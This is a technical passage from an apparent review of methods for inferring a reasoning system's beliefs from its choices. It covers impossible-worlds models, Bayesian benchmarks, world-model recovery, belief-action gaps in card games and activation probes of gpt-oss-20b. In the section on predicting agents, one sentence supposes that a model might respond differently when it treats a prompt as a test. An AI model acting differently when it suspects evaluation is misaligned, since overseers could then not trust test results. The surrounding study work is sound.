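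Current reasoning models can therefore draw fairly complex inferences from facts in a prompt when they can carry out the calculation in writing or with suitable tools, but their probabilities are not always consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probabilities for an outcome matched the ones implied by their answers about its possible causes. The models' coherence varied by a factor of about 4.5, and persistent errors were unrelated to how long the models reasoned. Models may reason longer about harder questions, so extra reasoning could still have an effect on a given question.

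Reasoning may also bring a model's stated probabilities closer to the beliefs behind its decisions. In the heart-disease task in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, GPT-5's decisions added about half as much information to its stated probabilities with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning.

### When the benchmark is wrong

A model's answer can depart from Bayes' rule even when the model hasn't missed an inference. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) studied several ways for language models to update their probabilities on new evidence, and measured the *information processing gap*, the deviation from a Bayesian update. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did.

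Chen and colleagues explain this by saying that the models' probabilistic assumptions were wrong. According to Filbry and colleagues, the study calculated its Bayesian benchmark from each model's own starting probabilities and estimates of how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. If those estimates are poor, applying Bayes' rule to them correctly still gives a poor answer.

Suppose a model starts with a 20 per cent probability that a patient has a disease, and estimates that a symptom is twice as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. Bayes' rule then gives 33 per cent for a patient with the symptom, but the model's direct answer is 50 per cent. If the starting probability was right and the symptom is actually four times as likely in patients with the disease, 50 per cent is correct. An observer who relied on the model's stated estimate would record an error of 17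 percentage points and blame the model's inference, when the model had judged the patient correctly and misreported how informative the symptom was. Stating the relevant probabilities in the prompt, as in the protein experiments, removes this source of error as long as the model uses them.

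## Modelling a system that does not draw every logical consequence

An observer who finds that a system misses inferences still needs a way to predict its choices. One option is to keep probabilities and utilities but add *impossible worlds*, which are logically inconsistent or incomplete states. For example, a system that thinks 1,003 might be prime gives some probability to a world where it is prime, although 1,003 is 17 × 59.

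Lipman starts with the real states and with choices after consistent information, and derives the impossible worlds from those choices. Lipman gives three reasons for not listing the impossible worlds in advance and applying the usual theory to the longer list. First, the theory would require the system to rank every act defined on the longer list, so a limited reasoner would have to compare far more options than a perfect one. Second, the observer would have no principled way to decide which impossible worlds to include. Third, the theory relies on sensible choices after every event, and it is hard to know what someone should do after learning that envelope A holds 10 dollars more than B, B 10 more than C, and C 10 more than A.

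### Which equivalences the system recognises

Suppose a parcel is in either the north depot or the south depot, and a prompt can contain any of these statements:

- p: "The parcel is in the north depot."
- p′: "The parcel is in the south depot if 1,003 is a prime number, and in the north depot if it is not."
- q: "The parcel is in the south depot."

Because 1,003 is not prime, p′ is true exactly when p is. (As in the earlier parcel example, a real test would need something harder.)

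The construction begins with four steps:

1. List the statements.
2. Work out which collections of statements can be true together. Here they are the empty collection, {p}, {p′}, {p, p′} and {q}. These are the information sets.
3. Take the collections to which no further statement can be added. These are the real states. In {p, p′} the parcel is in the north depot, and in {q} it is in the south depot. A statement is true in a state if it belongs to that collection, and false otherwise.
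4. Record how the system ranks acts after each information set I. Write this ranking as $\succsim_I$.

The system *recognises* two information sets as equivalent if they are logically equivalent and it ranks all acts in the same way after both:

$$I \equiv I' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad S(I)=S(I') \ \text{ and }\ \succsim_I \,=\, \succsim_{I'}.$$

Suppose the system makes the same choices after {p} as after {p, p′}, but different ones after {p′}. All three sets leave only the north state open, so a logically omniscient system would make the same choices after each. This system recognises that {p} is equivalent to {p, p′}, but not that both are equivalent to {p′}.

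Lipman uses these equivalences to define when one information set is at least as informative *to this system* as another:

$$I \ge^* I' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad I \equiv I \cup I' \ \text{ or }\ I \equiv I'.$$

In other words, if the system already has I, adding I′ makes no difference to its choices. In the example, {p} ≥* {p′} because adding p′ to p doesn't change the system's choices, but {p′} ≥* {p} is false because adding p to p′ does.

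### When suitable worlds exist

The observer now looks for a larger set of worlds, S*, that includes all the real states. S*(I) is the set of worlds in S* where every statement in I is true. S* *preserves* the system's equivalences if S*(I) = S*(I′) exactly when I ≡ I′.

One extra world is enough for the depot example. In that world, p′ is true and p is false, as they would be if 1,003 were prime and the parcel were in the south depot. The sets {p} and {p, p′} then leave only the north state open, while {p′} leaves both the north state and the extra world open.

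By Lipman's Theorem 1, S* preserves the equivalences if and only if

$$I \ge^* I' \iff S^*(I) \subseteq S^*(I').$$

This holds because the worlds where everything in I ∪ I′ is true are the worlds in both S*(I) and S*(I′). Adding I′ to I therefore rules out no further worlds exactly when S*(I) is a subset of S*(I′).

By Theorem 2, a set of worlds that preserves the equivalences exists if and only if the system's rankings are *consistent*. Consistency has two parts:

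- **Transitivity:** if I ≥* I′ and I′ ≥* I″, then I ≥* I″.
- **Combination:** I ≥* I′ if and only if I ≥* {φ} for every statement φ in I′.

Both parts are true for any suitable set of worlds. If one set of worlds lies inside a second, and the second lies inside a third, the first lies inside the third. S*(I′) contains just the worlds where every statement in I′ is true, so S*(I) lies inside S*(I′) exactly when it lies inside S*({φ}) for each φ in I′.

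Lipman shows that consistency is enough by constructing the worlds. Let cl(I) contain every statement that appears in at least one information set the system recognises as equivalent to I. Each such collection is a world. Under consistency, the system recognises I as equivalent to cl(I), and any world that contains I also contains all of cl(I). Two information sets are therefore true in the same worlds exactly when the system recognises them as equivalent. In the example, cl({p}) is {p, p′}, which is the real north state, and cl({p′}) is {p′}, which is the added world.

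Consistency does not require good reasoning. A system satisfies it if it recognises every logical equivalence, but also if it recognises only that each information set is equivalent to itself.

### Two systems that no set of worlds can represent

A system with limited reasoning can violate transitivity. Suppose every prompt first gives the rule that parcels with red labels are fragile, then the rule that fragile parcels are in the north depot. The system reads from the top, applies the first rule whose condition the prompt states as a fact, and then stops.

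| Facts in the prompt | Facts the system acts on |
|---|---|
| red | red, fragile |
| red, fragile | red, fragile |
| fragile | fragile, north |
| fragile, north | fragile, north |
| red, north | red, fragile, north |

Adding "fragile" to "red" does not change the system's choices, and neither does adding "north" to "fragile", so {red} ≥* {fragile} and {fragile} ≥* {north}. But adding "north" to "red" does change its choices. If a set of worlds preserved the first two relations, the parcel would be fragile in every world where its label was red, and in the north depot in every world where it was fragile. It would then be in the north depot in every world where its label was red, so adding "north" to "red" could not change the system's choices.

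Lipman expects a fixed reasoning budget to produce this pattern, but such a budget does not guarantee it. A different system, told that the parcel is red and fragile, might use its single step to infer that the parcel is in the north depot. The system's choices after {red} and {red, fragile} would then differ, so {red} ≥* {fragile} would not hold and this violation of transitivity would disappear. The observer would have to add a world where the parcel is red but not fragile, even if the system's bets showed that it had inferred "fragile" from "red". This is because the ordering compares whole rankings of acts and does not always track individual conclusions.

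The combination condition fails for a system that can extract two facts separately but can't use them together. Suppose every prompt says that parcels packed on Fridays have red labels, that parcels packed on Fridays are heavy, and that heavy parcels with red labels are in the north depot. The system can draw conclusions from a single fact, but it combines two facts only when the prompt states both.

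When told that the parcel was packed on a Friday, this system infers that the parcel has a red label and that it is heavy, but does not infer where it is. Adding either conclusion alone to the prompt has no effect, but adding both leads the system to infer that the parcel is at the north depot. So {Friday} ≥* {red} and {Friday} ≥* {heavy}, but {Friday} ≥* {red, heavy} is false. No set of worlds can reproduce this pattern, because if every Friday world has a red label and every Friday world has a heavy parcel, then both are true in every Friday world, and stating them together rules out none of those worlds.

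Lipman accepts that such reasoners are quite plausible. A language model that answers without written reasoning might behave in either of these ways, so an observer should test for consistency before trying to identify impossible worlds.

### Adding probabilities

To predict choices, the observer also needs probabilities, utilities and an outcome for each act in each impossible world. Outcomes in real states stay the same. After receiving I, the system ranks acts by the usual expected-utility formula, with S*(I) in place of S(I). Lipman also requires the real states in S(I) to have positive total probability, unless the system is indifferent between all acts after I. Without this requirement, the observer could assign all the probability to impossible worlds and fit almost any choices.

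In the depot example, let the north and south states each have a probability of 0.4 and the added world a probability of 0.2. The system maximizes its average score. It can exchange 0.80 points for a ticket that is worth 1 point if the parcel is in the north depot and nothing in the added world.

| Information set | Worlds left open | Probability that the ticket pays | Choice at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
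| (nothing) | north, south, added | 0.40 | refuse |
| {p} | north | 1 | accept |
| {p, p′} | north | 1 | accept |
| {p′} | north, added | 0.67 | refuse |
| {q} | south | 0 | refuse |

After p′, the system divides its belief between the north state and the added world in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2. The ticket is then worth 0.67 points on average, which is less than its price.

Theorem 3 shows that a representation of this kind exists only if the rankings are consistent and each ranking can be described by giving every act a numerical score. These conditions are also sufficient if either the list of statements contains a contradiction or, roughly, the system ranks acts only by their outcomes in a given state once it treats that state as settled, using the same utilities for every state.

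In the proof, the analyst works from the most complete worlds to the least complete. When the analyst reaches cl(I), the outcomes in all the other worlds where I is true are already fixed. The analyst can then choose each act's outcome in cl(I) to make the act's total equal its score after I. The outcomes in real states are given, so the analyst cannot adjust them in this way, and the theorem therefore needs a further assumption. If the list contains a contradiction, the analyst can add an impossible copy of each real state and adjust the outcomes there.

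### What the choices leave open

Because the analyst can choose the outcomes in added worlds, the probabilities may not measure belief. In the depot example, the analyst could change the probabilities to 0.2 for the north state, 0.4 for the south state and 0.4 for the added world, and give each act in the added world the average of its outcomes in the two real states. The system's choices after all five information sets would stay the same, for every act, although the impossible world would be twice as probable as before. In one version of Lipman's proof, every world has the same probability and utility equals money, whatever the system's choices are.

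Lipman acknowledges that these outcomes are unrestricted and suggests looking for natural restrictions. In an experiment, the observer could restrict them by using what the added world represents. If 1,003 is prime in that world and p′ is true, then the parcel is in the south depot and the ticket pays nothing. The system will pay at most 0.67 for the ticket after p′, which then shows that it considers the added world half as probable as the north state.

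More information can also distinguish between competing models. *Impossible states at work* (Cozic, 2005) treats learning an implication as removing the states where it fails and rescaling the remaining probabilities. In the paper's example, an agent gives "sunny" a probability of 3/4 but "sunny or windy" only 3/8, because half of the total probability is on an impossible state where it is sunny but "sunny or windy" is false. When the agent learns that "sunny" implies "sunny or windy", it drops that state, and the two probabilities become 1/2 and 3/4.

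The depot system could similarly learn that 1,003 is 17 × 59, which removes the added world. The chance that the parcel is in the north depot then rises from 0.40 to 0.50 under the original probabilities, but falls to 0.33 under the alternative ones. An observer can tell the two models apart by telling the system only this fact and then offering it the ticket at 0.45.

The same choices may also fit more than one set of worlds. Lipman's construction produces a world where none of the three statements is true, as well as the one where only p′ is true, but the example works without it. The observer could also replace the world {p′} with the contradictory world {p′, q}, in which case the system still treats p′ as possible after learning that the parcel is in the south depot. Both versions preserve the same equivalences. The choices therefore show which conclusions the system fails to draw, but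 do not fully determine what it imagines instead.

An analyst may need to add a world even when a system misses no inferences. Suppose a system values tickets on the north and south depots at 0.40 points each, but a ticket on a fair coin toss at 0.50. It may be cautious about odds it does not know. An analyst can represent this with a probability of 0.2 on a world where the parcel is in neither depot and both tickets lose. Lipman proves that, under mild conditions, expected utility on an enlarged set of worlds can represent any system that recognises every logical equivalence, even if its choices break the usual rules for weighing outcomes across states. The evidence for a missed inference is therefore that the system chooses differently after equivalent information, and the need for an extra world is not enough.

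### A procedure for sampled choices

To apply the construction to a language model, an observer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a few statements and list the sets that can be true together. Keep any background rules the same in every prompt.
2. Choose a small menu of bets. For the depots, it could contain tickets on north and south at prices of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80.
3. Offer each bet after each information set, in new contexts, and record the acceptance rates.
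4. Compare the rates for each pair of logically equivalent information sets, and count the sets as recognised equivalents if every rate matches within a tolerance.
5. Use these results to determine when I ≥* I′, and check transitivity and combination.
6. If both hold, find the worlds, fix the outcomes in them from what the statements mean, and estimate the probabilities from the prices at which the model stops buying.

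As with null events, a few bets cannot prove a match in step 4. If the system's choices under two information sets differed on a seventh bet, the observer would need to add another world.

The tolerance creates a further problem, because equality within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose the model accepts a ticket in 90 per cent of runs after {p}, 86 per cent after {p, p′} and 82 per cent after {p′}. With a tolerance of 5 points, {p} matches {p, p′}, and {p, p′} matches {p′}, but {p} does not match {p′}. By the definition of ≥*, {p} and {p′} are each at least as informative as the other, yet they are not equivalent. No set of worlds can represent this combination, although it may arise only because the observer treats small differences as equality.

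One solution is to sort the comparisons into "same", "different" and "undecided". If "same" means a gap of at most 5 points and "different" means at least 15, two "same" results in a row cannot produce a "different" one, because the gaps add up to at most 10. Random error can still cause mistakes, so the observer should apply these limits to confidence intervals. The failures in the red-label and Friday examples would still be visible, because in both the acceptance rate for a ticket on the north depot could jump from near zero to near 100 per cent.

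A similar problem can arise when a system compares acts. It may not distinguish a prize of 10.0 points from one of 10.1, or 10.1 from 10.2, but still prefer 10.2 to 10.0. If indifference means equal scores, giving each act a single score cannot represent these preferences. Lipman suggests that a weaker representation might allow them, but he does not develop one.

The number of choices required also grows quickly. If a prompt can assert, deny or omit each of four independent statements, there are 3⁴ = 81 information sets, and each paraphrase or stated consequence adds more. With six bets, 81 information sets require 486 prompts. To have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that two equal acceptance rates match within 5 percentage points, the observer needs about 330 replies per prompt if the rates are near 95 per cent, and about 1,700 if they are near 50 per cent. The total is therefore roughly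 160,000 to 830,000 replies. Testing for one suspected failure needs far fewer replies. The depot example has only five information sets, and three of them are enough to show that the system misses the equivalence.

Varying the stakes would show whether the failure depends on effort. Lipman proposes holding the other information fixed, changing which acts are available, and using the resulting change in the system's worlds to measure how much effort computation takes. If explaining a model's choices requires an added world for a one-point ticket but not for a 1,000-point ticket, the model may be reasoning further when more depends on the answer.

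### Bets on the statements themselves

A different design needs only one ranking. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin start with bets that pay if a particular statement is true (*Failures of Contingent Thinking*, 2020). If φ implies ψ, a bet on ψ wins whenever a bet on φ does, so an agent that understands the implication should like the bet on ψ at least as much. They prove that only a preference for the bet on φ lets an observer conclude that the agent misses the implication.

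Before it receives any information, the depot system would value a bet on p at 0.40 points and a bet on p′ at 0.60, because p′ is also true in the added world. Its preference for the bet on p′ shows that it does not treat p′ as implying p. The observer can detect this without seeing what the system chooses after being told p, p′ or both. But the test can miss failures, because an agent that sees no connection between two statements might still happen to value the bets in the right order.

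These bets also cannot separate faulty logic from faulty probability. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show this with a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which 85 per cent of people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose someone gives "feminist" a probability of 3/4, "feminist bank teller" 1/2 and "bank teller" 1/4. Two models with three worlds fit these numbers:

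| | Faulty logic | Faulty probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Feminist" is true in | worlds 1 and 2 | worlds 1 and 2 |
| "Bank teller" is true in | world 2 | worlds 2 and 3 |
| "Feminist bank teller" is true in | worlds 2 and 3 | world 2 |
| Weights | 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up normally | 1/2 for world 2 alone, but 1/4 for worlds 2 and 3 together |

In the faulty-logic model, Linda is a feminist bank teller in world 3 but not a bank teller, so world 3 is impossible. In the faulty-probability model, every world is possible, but one set of worlds gets less weight than a smaller set inside it. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that a large class of behaviour can be represented by either kind of model. But if an agent values bets on two logically equivalent statements differently, as the depot system does, no weighting of possible worlds can represent its choices, because both statements are true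 in the same possible worlds.

An agent may also reason correctly from different background assumptions. Someone who would rather bet that water is above 150 degrees than that it is boiling may have missed an inference, or may be thinking in Fahrenheit. If the agent's reasoning meets certain conditions, including recognizing every purely logical implication, the observer can tell which of its own background assumptions the agent shares, because the agent would bet on those as readily as on a certainty. The earlier bets on premises use the same idea.

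### Lists, awareness and algorithms

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare impossible worlds with three other models of limited reasoning:

- A *syntactic* model lists the statements the agent knows.
- In an *awareness* model, the agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible and the agent is also aware of it.
- In an *algorithmic* model, the agent knows a statement if a specified procedure answers "yes" when given it.

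For any finite list of statements, an analyst can build a model of each of the four kinds in which the agent knows exactly those statements. An observer who knows only what a system is certain of after one information set therefore can't tell which kind of model fits it. The result sometimes relies on an agent that considers no world possible, which the analyst must rule out when assigning probabilities to worlds.

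Graded bets provide more evidence. In the awareness model with probabilities, every world is logically possible, so equivalent statements always have equal probabilities. The model therefore cannot explain why the depot system values a bet on p at 0.40 and a bet on p′ at 0.60. With impossible worlds, the only general limit is that each statement's probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation can add up to more or less than 1.

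Cozic points out a related difficulty with using awareness to explain decisions. Standard decision rules depend on which worlds the agent considers possible and on the outcomes in those worlds, so a separate list of statements the agent is aware of does not affect choices made by these rules. The analyst could invent a rule that uses the list, but it is unclear what that rule should be. Impossible worlds avoid the problem because the usual rules apply to them unchanged.

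Awareness models are more useful when a system has not thought of a concept. In the version common in economics, an agent that is unaware of a basic fact is also unaware of every statement that mentions it. A system that has not considered public holidays should therefore fail to apply any rule about them, and a neutral question about whether today is a holiday should help. If the question doesn't help but writing out the calculation does, limited computation is a better explanation.

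Lipman's impossible worlds cannot represent the system that applies one rule and stops, or the one that combines only stated facts. An algorithmic model can represent both, because each system is an algorithm. After a single information set, one impossible world containing every statement the algorithm accepts can reproduce its choices. Lipman's construction fails because it must use the same worlds to explain the choices after every information set. Comparing choices across information sets can therefore distinguish his model from a particular algorithm.

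However, any finite record of choices fits some algorithm, and it also fits a model that lists the known statements separately for each information set. To make a testable prediction, the observer has to specify the algorithm in advance. Halpern and Pucella give the example of a standard computer security model, in which an eavesdropper can split messages into parts and decrypt them with keys it holds, but cannot break encryption any other way. Under this model, an eavesdropper that intercepts an encrypted message will act on the contents only if it has the key or can extract the key from other messages. A single choice that depended on the contents when no key was available would refute the model, unless the eavesdropper had guessed correctly.

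## Checking the result against new situations and internal activations

### Recovering a structure that is already known

An analysis can fit every recorded choice and still infer the wrong beliefs. The observer can test for this by first running the analysis on a simulated agent, a short program whose beliefs, preferences and mistakes the observer has chosen. The program should make as many choices as the real experiment will collect.

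Suppose the simulated agent assigns a 30 per cent probability to a patient having a disease, but counts each point lost as much as 1.5 points gained. It accepts a bet that risks 1 point only if the gain is at least 3.5 points. The threshold formula, 1/(r + 1), converts that switching point into a belief of 22 per cent, so this much dislike of losses would lower the observer's estimate by 8 percentage points. Other simulated agents should make the mistakes the tests are meant to distinguish, such as skipping a premise or reading both premises and failing to combine them. If the analysis gives both of these agents the same diagnosis, the observer needs to change the tests before using them on a real model.

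Trained agents in artificial environments allow a similar check, because the observer knows the facts that the agent had to learn. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover those facts from an agent's choices among goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with an unknown probability. The observer asks it either to press the red button and then have the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or to press the blue button and then have it open more than k times. The first press commits the robot to one alternative. If the door opens with probability 0.35, the chance of at most 6 openings is 0.42 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.60. A robot that maximizes its chance of success therefore presses blue when k is 6 or less and red when k is 7 or more. The observer sees the switch at 7 and, without watching any pushes, estimates the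 probability as 7/20.

The general result covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state and does not randomize. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ satisfies

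$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.105. Lowering that limit to about 0.01 would take goals of about 5,000 steps. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the limit at 51 steps is 0.021, about twice P.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to it. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

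They also proved that an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals reveals no useful limits on these probabilities. Its choice can show which action is more likely to succeed, but not how likely success is. Bets at several thresholds avoid this problem.

The theorem's method recovers the environment's true probabilities, which a competent agent must have learned in some form. To recover the agent's own beliefs, including mistaken ones, an observer must instead assume that the agent's choices would nearly maximize its success if its own model of the world were correct. The same method then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. Neither version shows that the agent consults a model when it plans.

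Language models usually choose with some randomness, which the original theorem excludes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to such agents, provided δ is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives achieves at least half the best success rate, but its choices reveal nothing. With the same figures as before, the error bound at 51 steps rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

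The extension also covers agents that cannot fully see their state, but the goals still refer to the actual states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that could see nothing could be optimal without learning how the environment works. The choice of goals therefore limits what the observer can recover.

### How often random choices would pass

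Some tests are easy to pass by luck or habit. In six of the nine cells of the camera test, a model that accepted every offer would match a system that notices missing messages. A model that accepted half of all bets at random would have the same acceptance rate after every information set, so an observer using the procedure based on Lipman's construction would conclude that it recognises every logical equivalence. Comparing its choices after "north depot" and "south depot" would reveal the problem, because its acceptance rates would match there too, even though the information differs. The observer should run a random chooser and a constant one through the whole analysis and report their scores next to the model's.

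In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) calculated near-equilibrium strategies for five small card and board games with hidden information. They then used Bayes' rule to find what a player should believe at each decision if the opponent followed these strategies. At each decision, they asked a language model for an action and, in a separate call, for its belief about the hidden information. They scored the stated belief against the calculated one, and the action against the best responses to the stated belief.

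One of the games, Kuhn poker, has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose a player holds the queen and checks, and the opponent bets. In equilibrium, the opponent always bets here with the king and bets a third of the time with the jack, so the chance of a king is 75 per cent. Folding loses 1 point, while calling wins 2 points against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so calling is better if the player puts the chance of a king below 75 per cent. A model that states a 60 per cent chance of a king and folds has a belief error of 0.15, and its action contradicts its stated belief. A player choosing at random between calling and folding would act consistently with its stated belief half the time.

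The study tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral NeMo, none of them trained as a reasoning model. The table gives the share of actions that were best responses to the stated belief in three of the games, at a temperature of zero and without memory of earlier hands:

| Game | Random chooser | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
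| Leduc poker | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Qwen's lowest score here is in Liar's Dice, but that score is also the furthest above chance. OLMo's 0.52 in Kuhn poker is almost the same as a random chooser's score, so it is little evidence of partial consistency.

The stated beliefs were also inaccurate. Their average distance from the calculated beliefs was between 0.250 and 0.288, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. A player who never updated the starting probabilities would have been closer, at 0.17 to 0.23 across the study's conditions.

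A model that always takes the same action can also produce agreement by coincidence. The model did this in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium strategy called for different actions in different situations. Kingston and colleagues therefore withheld 57 of 180 belief scores, mostly because they could not establish from the run that the model responded to its situation. Where actions did respond in most situations, agreement was 0.19 above chance for Qwen, 0.17 above for Mistral and 0.04 below for OLMo. Raising the temperature to 0.2 cut the number of combinations with constant actions from 16 to 5 out of 46, so much of the constancy came from always taking the model's most probable reply.

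The gap between beliefs and actions may be partly due to the prompts. The belief prompt told the model to assume that it could not exploit its opponent, while the action prompt did not describe the opponent. The calculated beliefs are also correct only for opponents that play the equilibrium. If an opponent always bets, a bet gives no information about its hand, so the right belief in the poker example would be 50 per cent.

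### Predicting choices after new information

The next check is to predict what the system will choose when given information sets that the observer did not use in the analysis. The held-out tests of the latent-belief model covered new cases and new wordings, but did not change the information about a given case.

Suppose a model's bets imply a 10 per cent chance of kidney disease with no facts about the patient, 20 per cent if the patient is 70, and 25 per cent if the patient has diabetes. Being 70 multiplies the odds by 2.25, and diabetes multiplies them by 3. If the model treats the two facts as independent evidence, its belief after learning both should be about 43 per cent, and it should accept a bet with a threshold of 33.3 per cent. If it uses only the stronger fact, its belief should stay at 25 per cent and it should decline. A belief between these values might mean the model knows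 diabetes is more common in older people, so the two facts partly overlap. The observer should write down each account's prediction before giving the model both facts. The predictions should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming the model will choose as it did when given the most similar set of facts.

Predictions are harder when the situation changes as well as the information. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can infer from an agent's past behaviour about its choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent has a causal model of how things affect one another and takes the action with the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of each action in the original environment. The observer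 knows those probabilities but not the rest of the agent's model.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the original data, 40 per cent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among them, B always works and A works half the time. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. For the 40 per cent who would have had that level anyway, B's advantage is 0.5. The data do not show how the other 60 per cent would respond at that level. The AI might believe that only B would work for them, or that only A would. Its estimate of B's average advantage could therefore be anywhere between

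$$0.4\times 0.5-0.6=-0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4\times 0.5+0.6=0.8.$$

The observer can't rule out either treatment. More generally, let s be the share of cases that already had the new value, and g the average advantage of one action over another in those cases, with utility between 0 and 1. If the actions do not affect that value and the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out the worse action exactly when

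$$s\,g-(1-s)>0.$$

With g = 0.5, s would have to be above two thirds. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if only one action remains.

Weaker assumptions leave more possibilities open:

| Assumption | Lowest possible advantage of B over A | Lowest possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
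| Its probabilities are within a distance of 0.1 of the true ones | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a substitute goal, met in at least 90% of the cases where treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

The last row holds for any data, so in that case past behaviour doesn't help predict the next choice. Data from several environments can narrow the range. But some beliefs cannot be inferred even in the original environment, such as whether the AI thinks a decision would have turned out equally well had the patient belonged to another group.

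These limits don't rule out recovering a world model from choices among goals. That method finds how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, but these probabilities don't determine how variables within a state affect one another. Two causal models can give all the same probabilities yet predict different results when a drug fixes one of the variables.

With a language model, the observer can often describe the new situation in a prompt and record the choice instead of deducing it. The limits of deduction matter most when a prompt cannot reproduce the situation, or when the model would respond differently if it treated the prompt as a test.

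### Reading beliefs from activations

Evidence from inside the model can help choose between accounts that predict the same behaviour. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small program trained to predict some fact from these activations, such as the location of an object described in the prompt.

Okcu and colleagues combined probes with observed choices in a study of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a nine-by-nine text grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, then moved left, right, up or down. The analysis covered 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

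The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. One set used activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and another used activations at the end of the reasoning. Together, the probes gave a probability q(s) for each of the 142 possible states. To infer the model's values, they used a simple form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumed that the model tends to move to states with higher values and assigned each state a number so that the observed moves were as probable as possible.

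Write V(s, a) for the value of the state that move a leads to from state s. The expected regret of a move is how much value it loses, on average over q, compared with choosing the best move in each state. It has two parts:

$$R=\max_b\sum_s q(s)V(s,b)-\sum_s q(s)V(s,a),$$

$$I=\sum_s q(s)\max_b V(s,b)-\max_b\sum_s q(s)V(s,b).$$

R is the *belief-action gap*, the value lost by not taking the best move for the decoded belief. I is the value of knowing the state exactly before moving.

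Suppose the probes assign probability 0.6 to the agent being in cell A and 0.4 to it being in cell B. Moving right is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, moving up is worth 0 in A and 1 in B, and all other moves are worth 0. The expected value is 0.6 for moving right and 0.4 for moving up, while knowing the cell would guarantee 1. If the model moves up, its regret is 0.6, which is the sum of a belief-action gap of 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) and a value of information of 0.4 (1 − 0.6).

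| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves agreed better with the decoded beliefs, but those beliefs were less precise. In states outside their training data, the probes decoded the agent's exact position correctly 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the estimate of the state more precise.

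The fall in the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, which puts the two gaps on slightly different scales. The fitted values also predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves in new states before reasoning, compared with 45.2 per cent after it and 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. Part of the gap may therefore come from values that fitted the earlier moves badly. The model may also have remained sure of its position despite the less precise beliefs, since the grid was still in its context and the activations at the end of the reasoning may have contained more about the chosen move than about the position.

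### Editing the reasoning and the activations

To find out what affects a choice, the researchers first combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent, depending on where they cut the text. It gave the move from the decision that supplied the prompt only 13 to 17 per cent.

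A single sentence could have a similar effect. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its first choice less than 70 per cent, and switched in 62.5 per cent of cases if it had given its first choice 95 per cent or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases.

Edits to the activations did much less. The researchers chose activations that predicted well how decided the model was, taken from up to 12 tokens (words or parts of words) at the end of the reasoning so far. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. The model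 could still have drawn on the earlier text, which was unchanged. Also, activations that predict how decided a model is need not control which move it picks. Okcu and colleagues accept that other edits might have worked, and that their results do not show that the model doesn't use the information.

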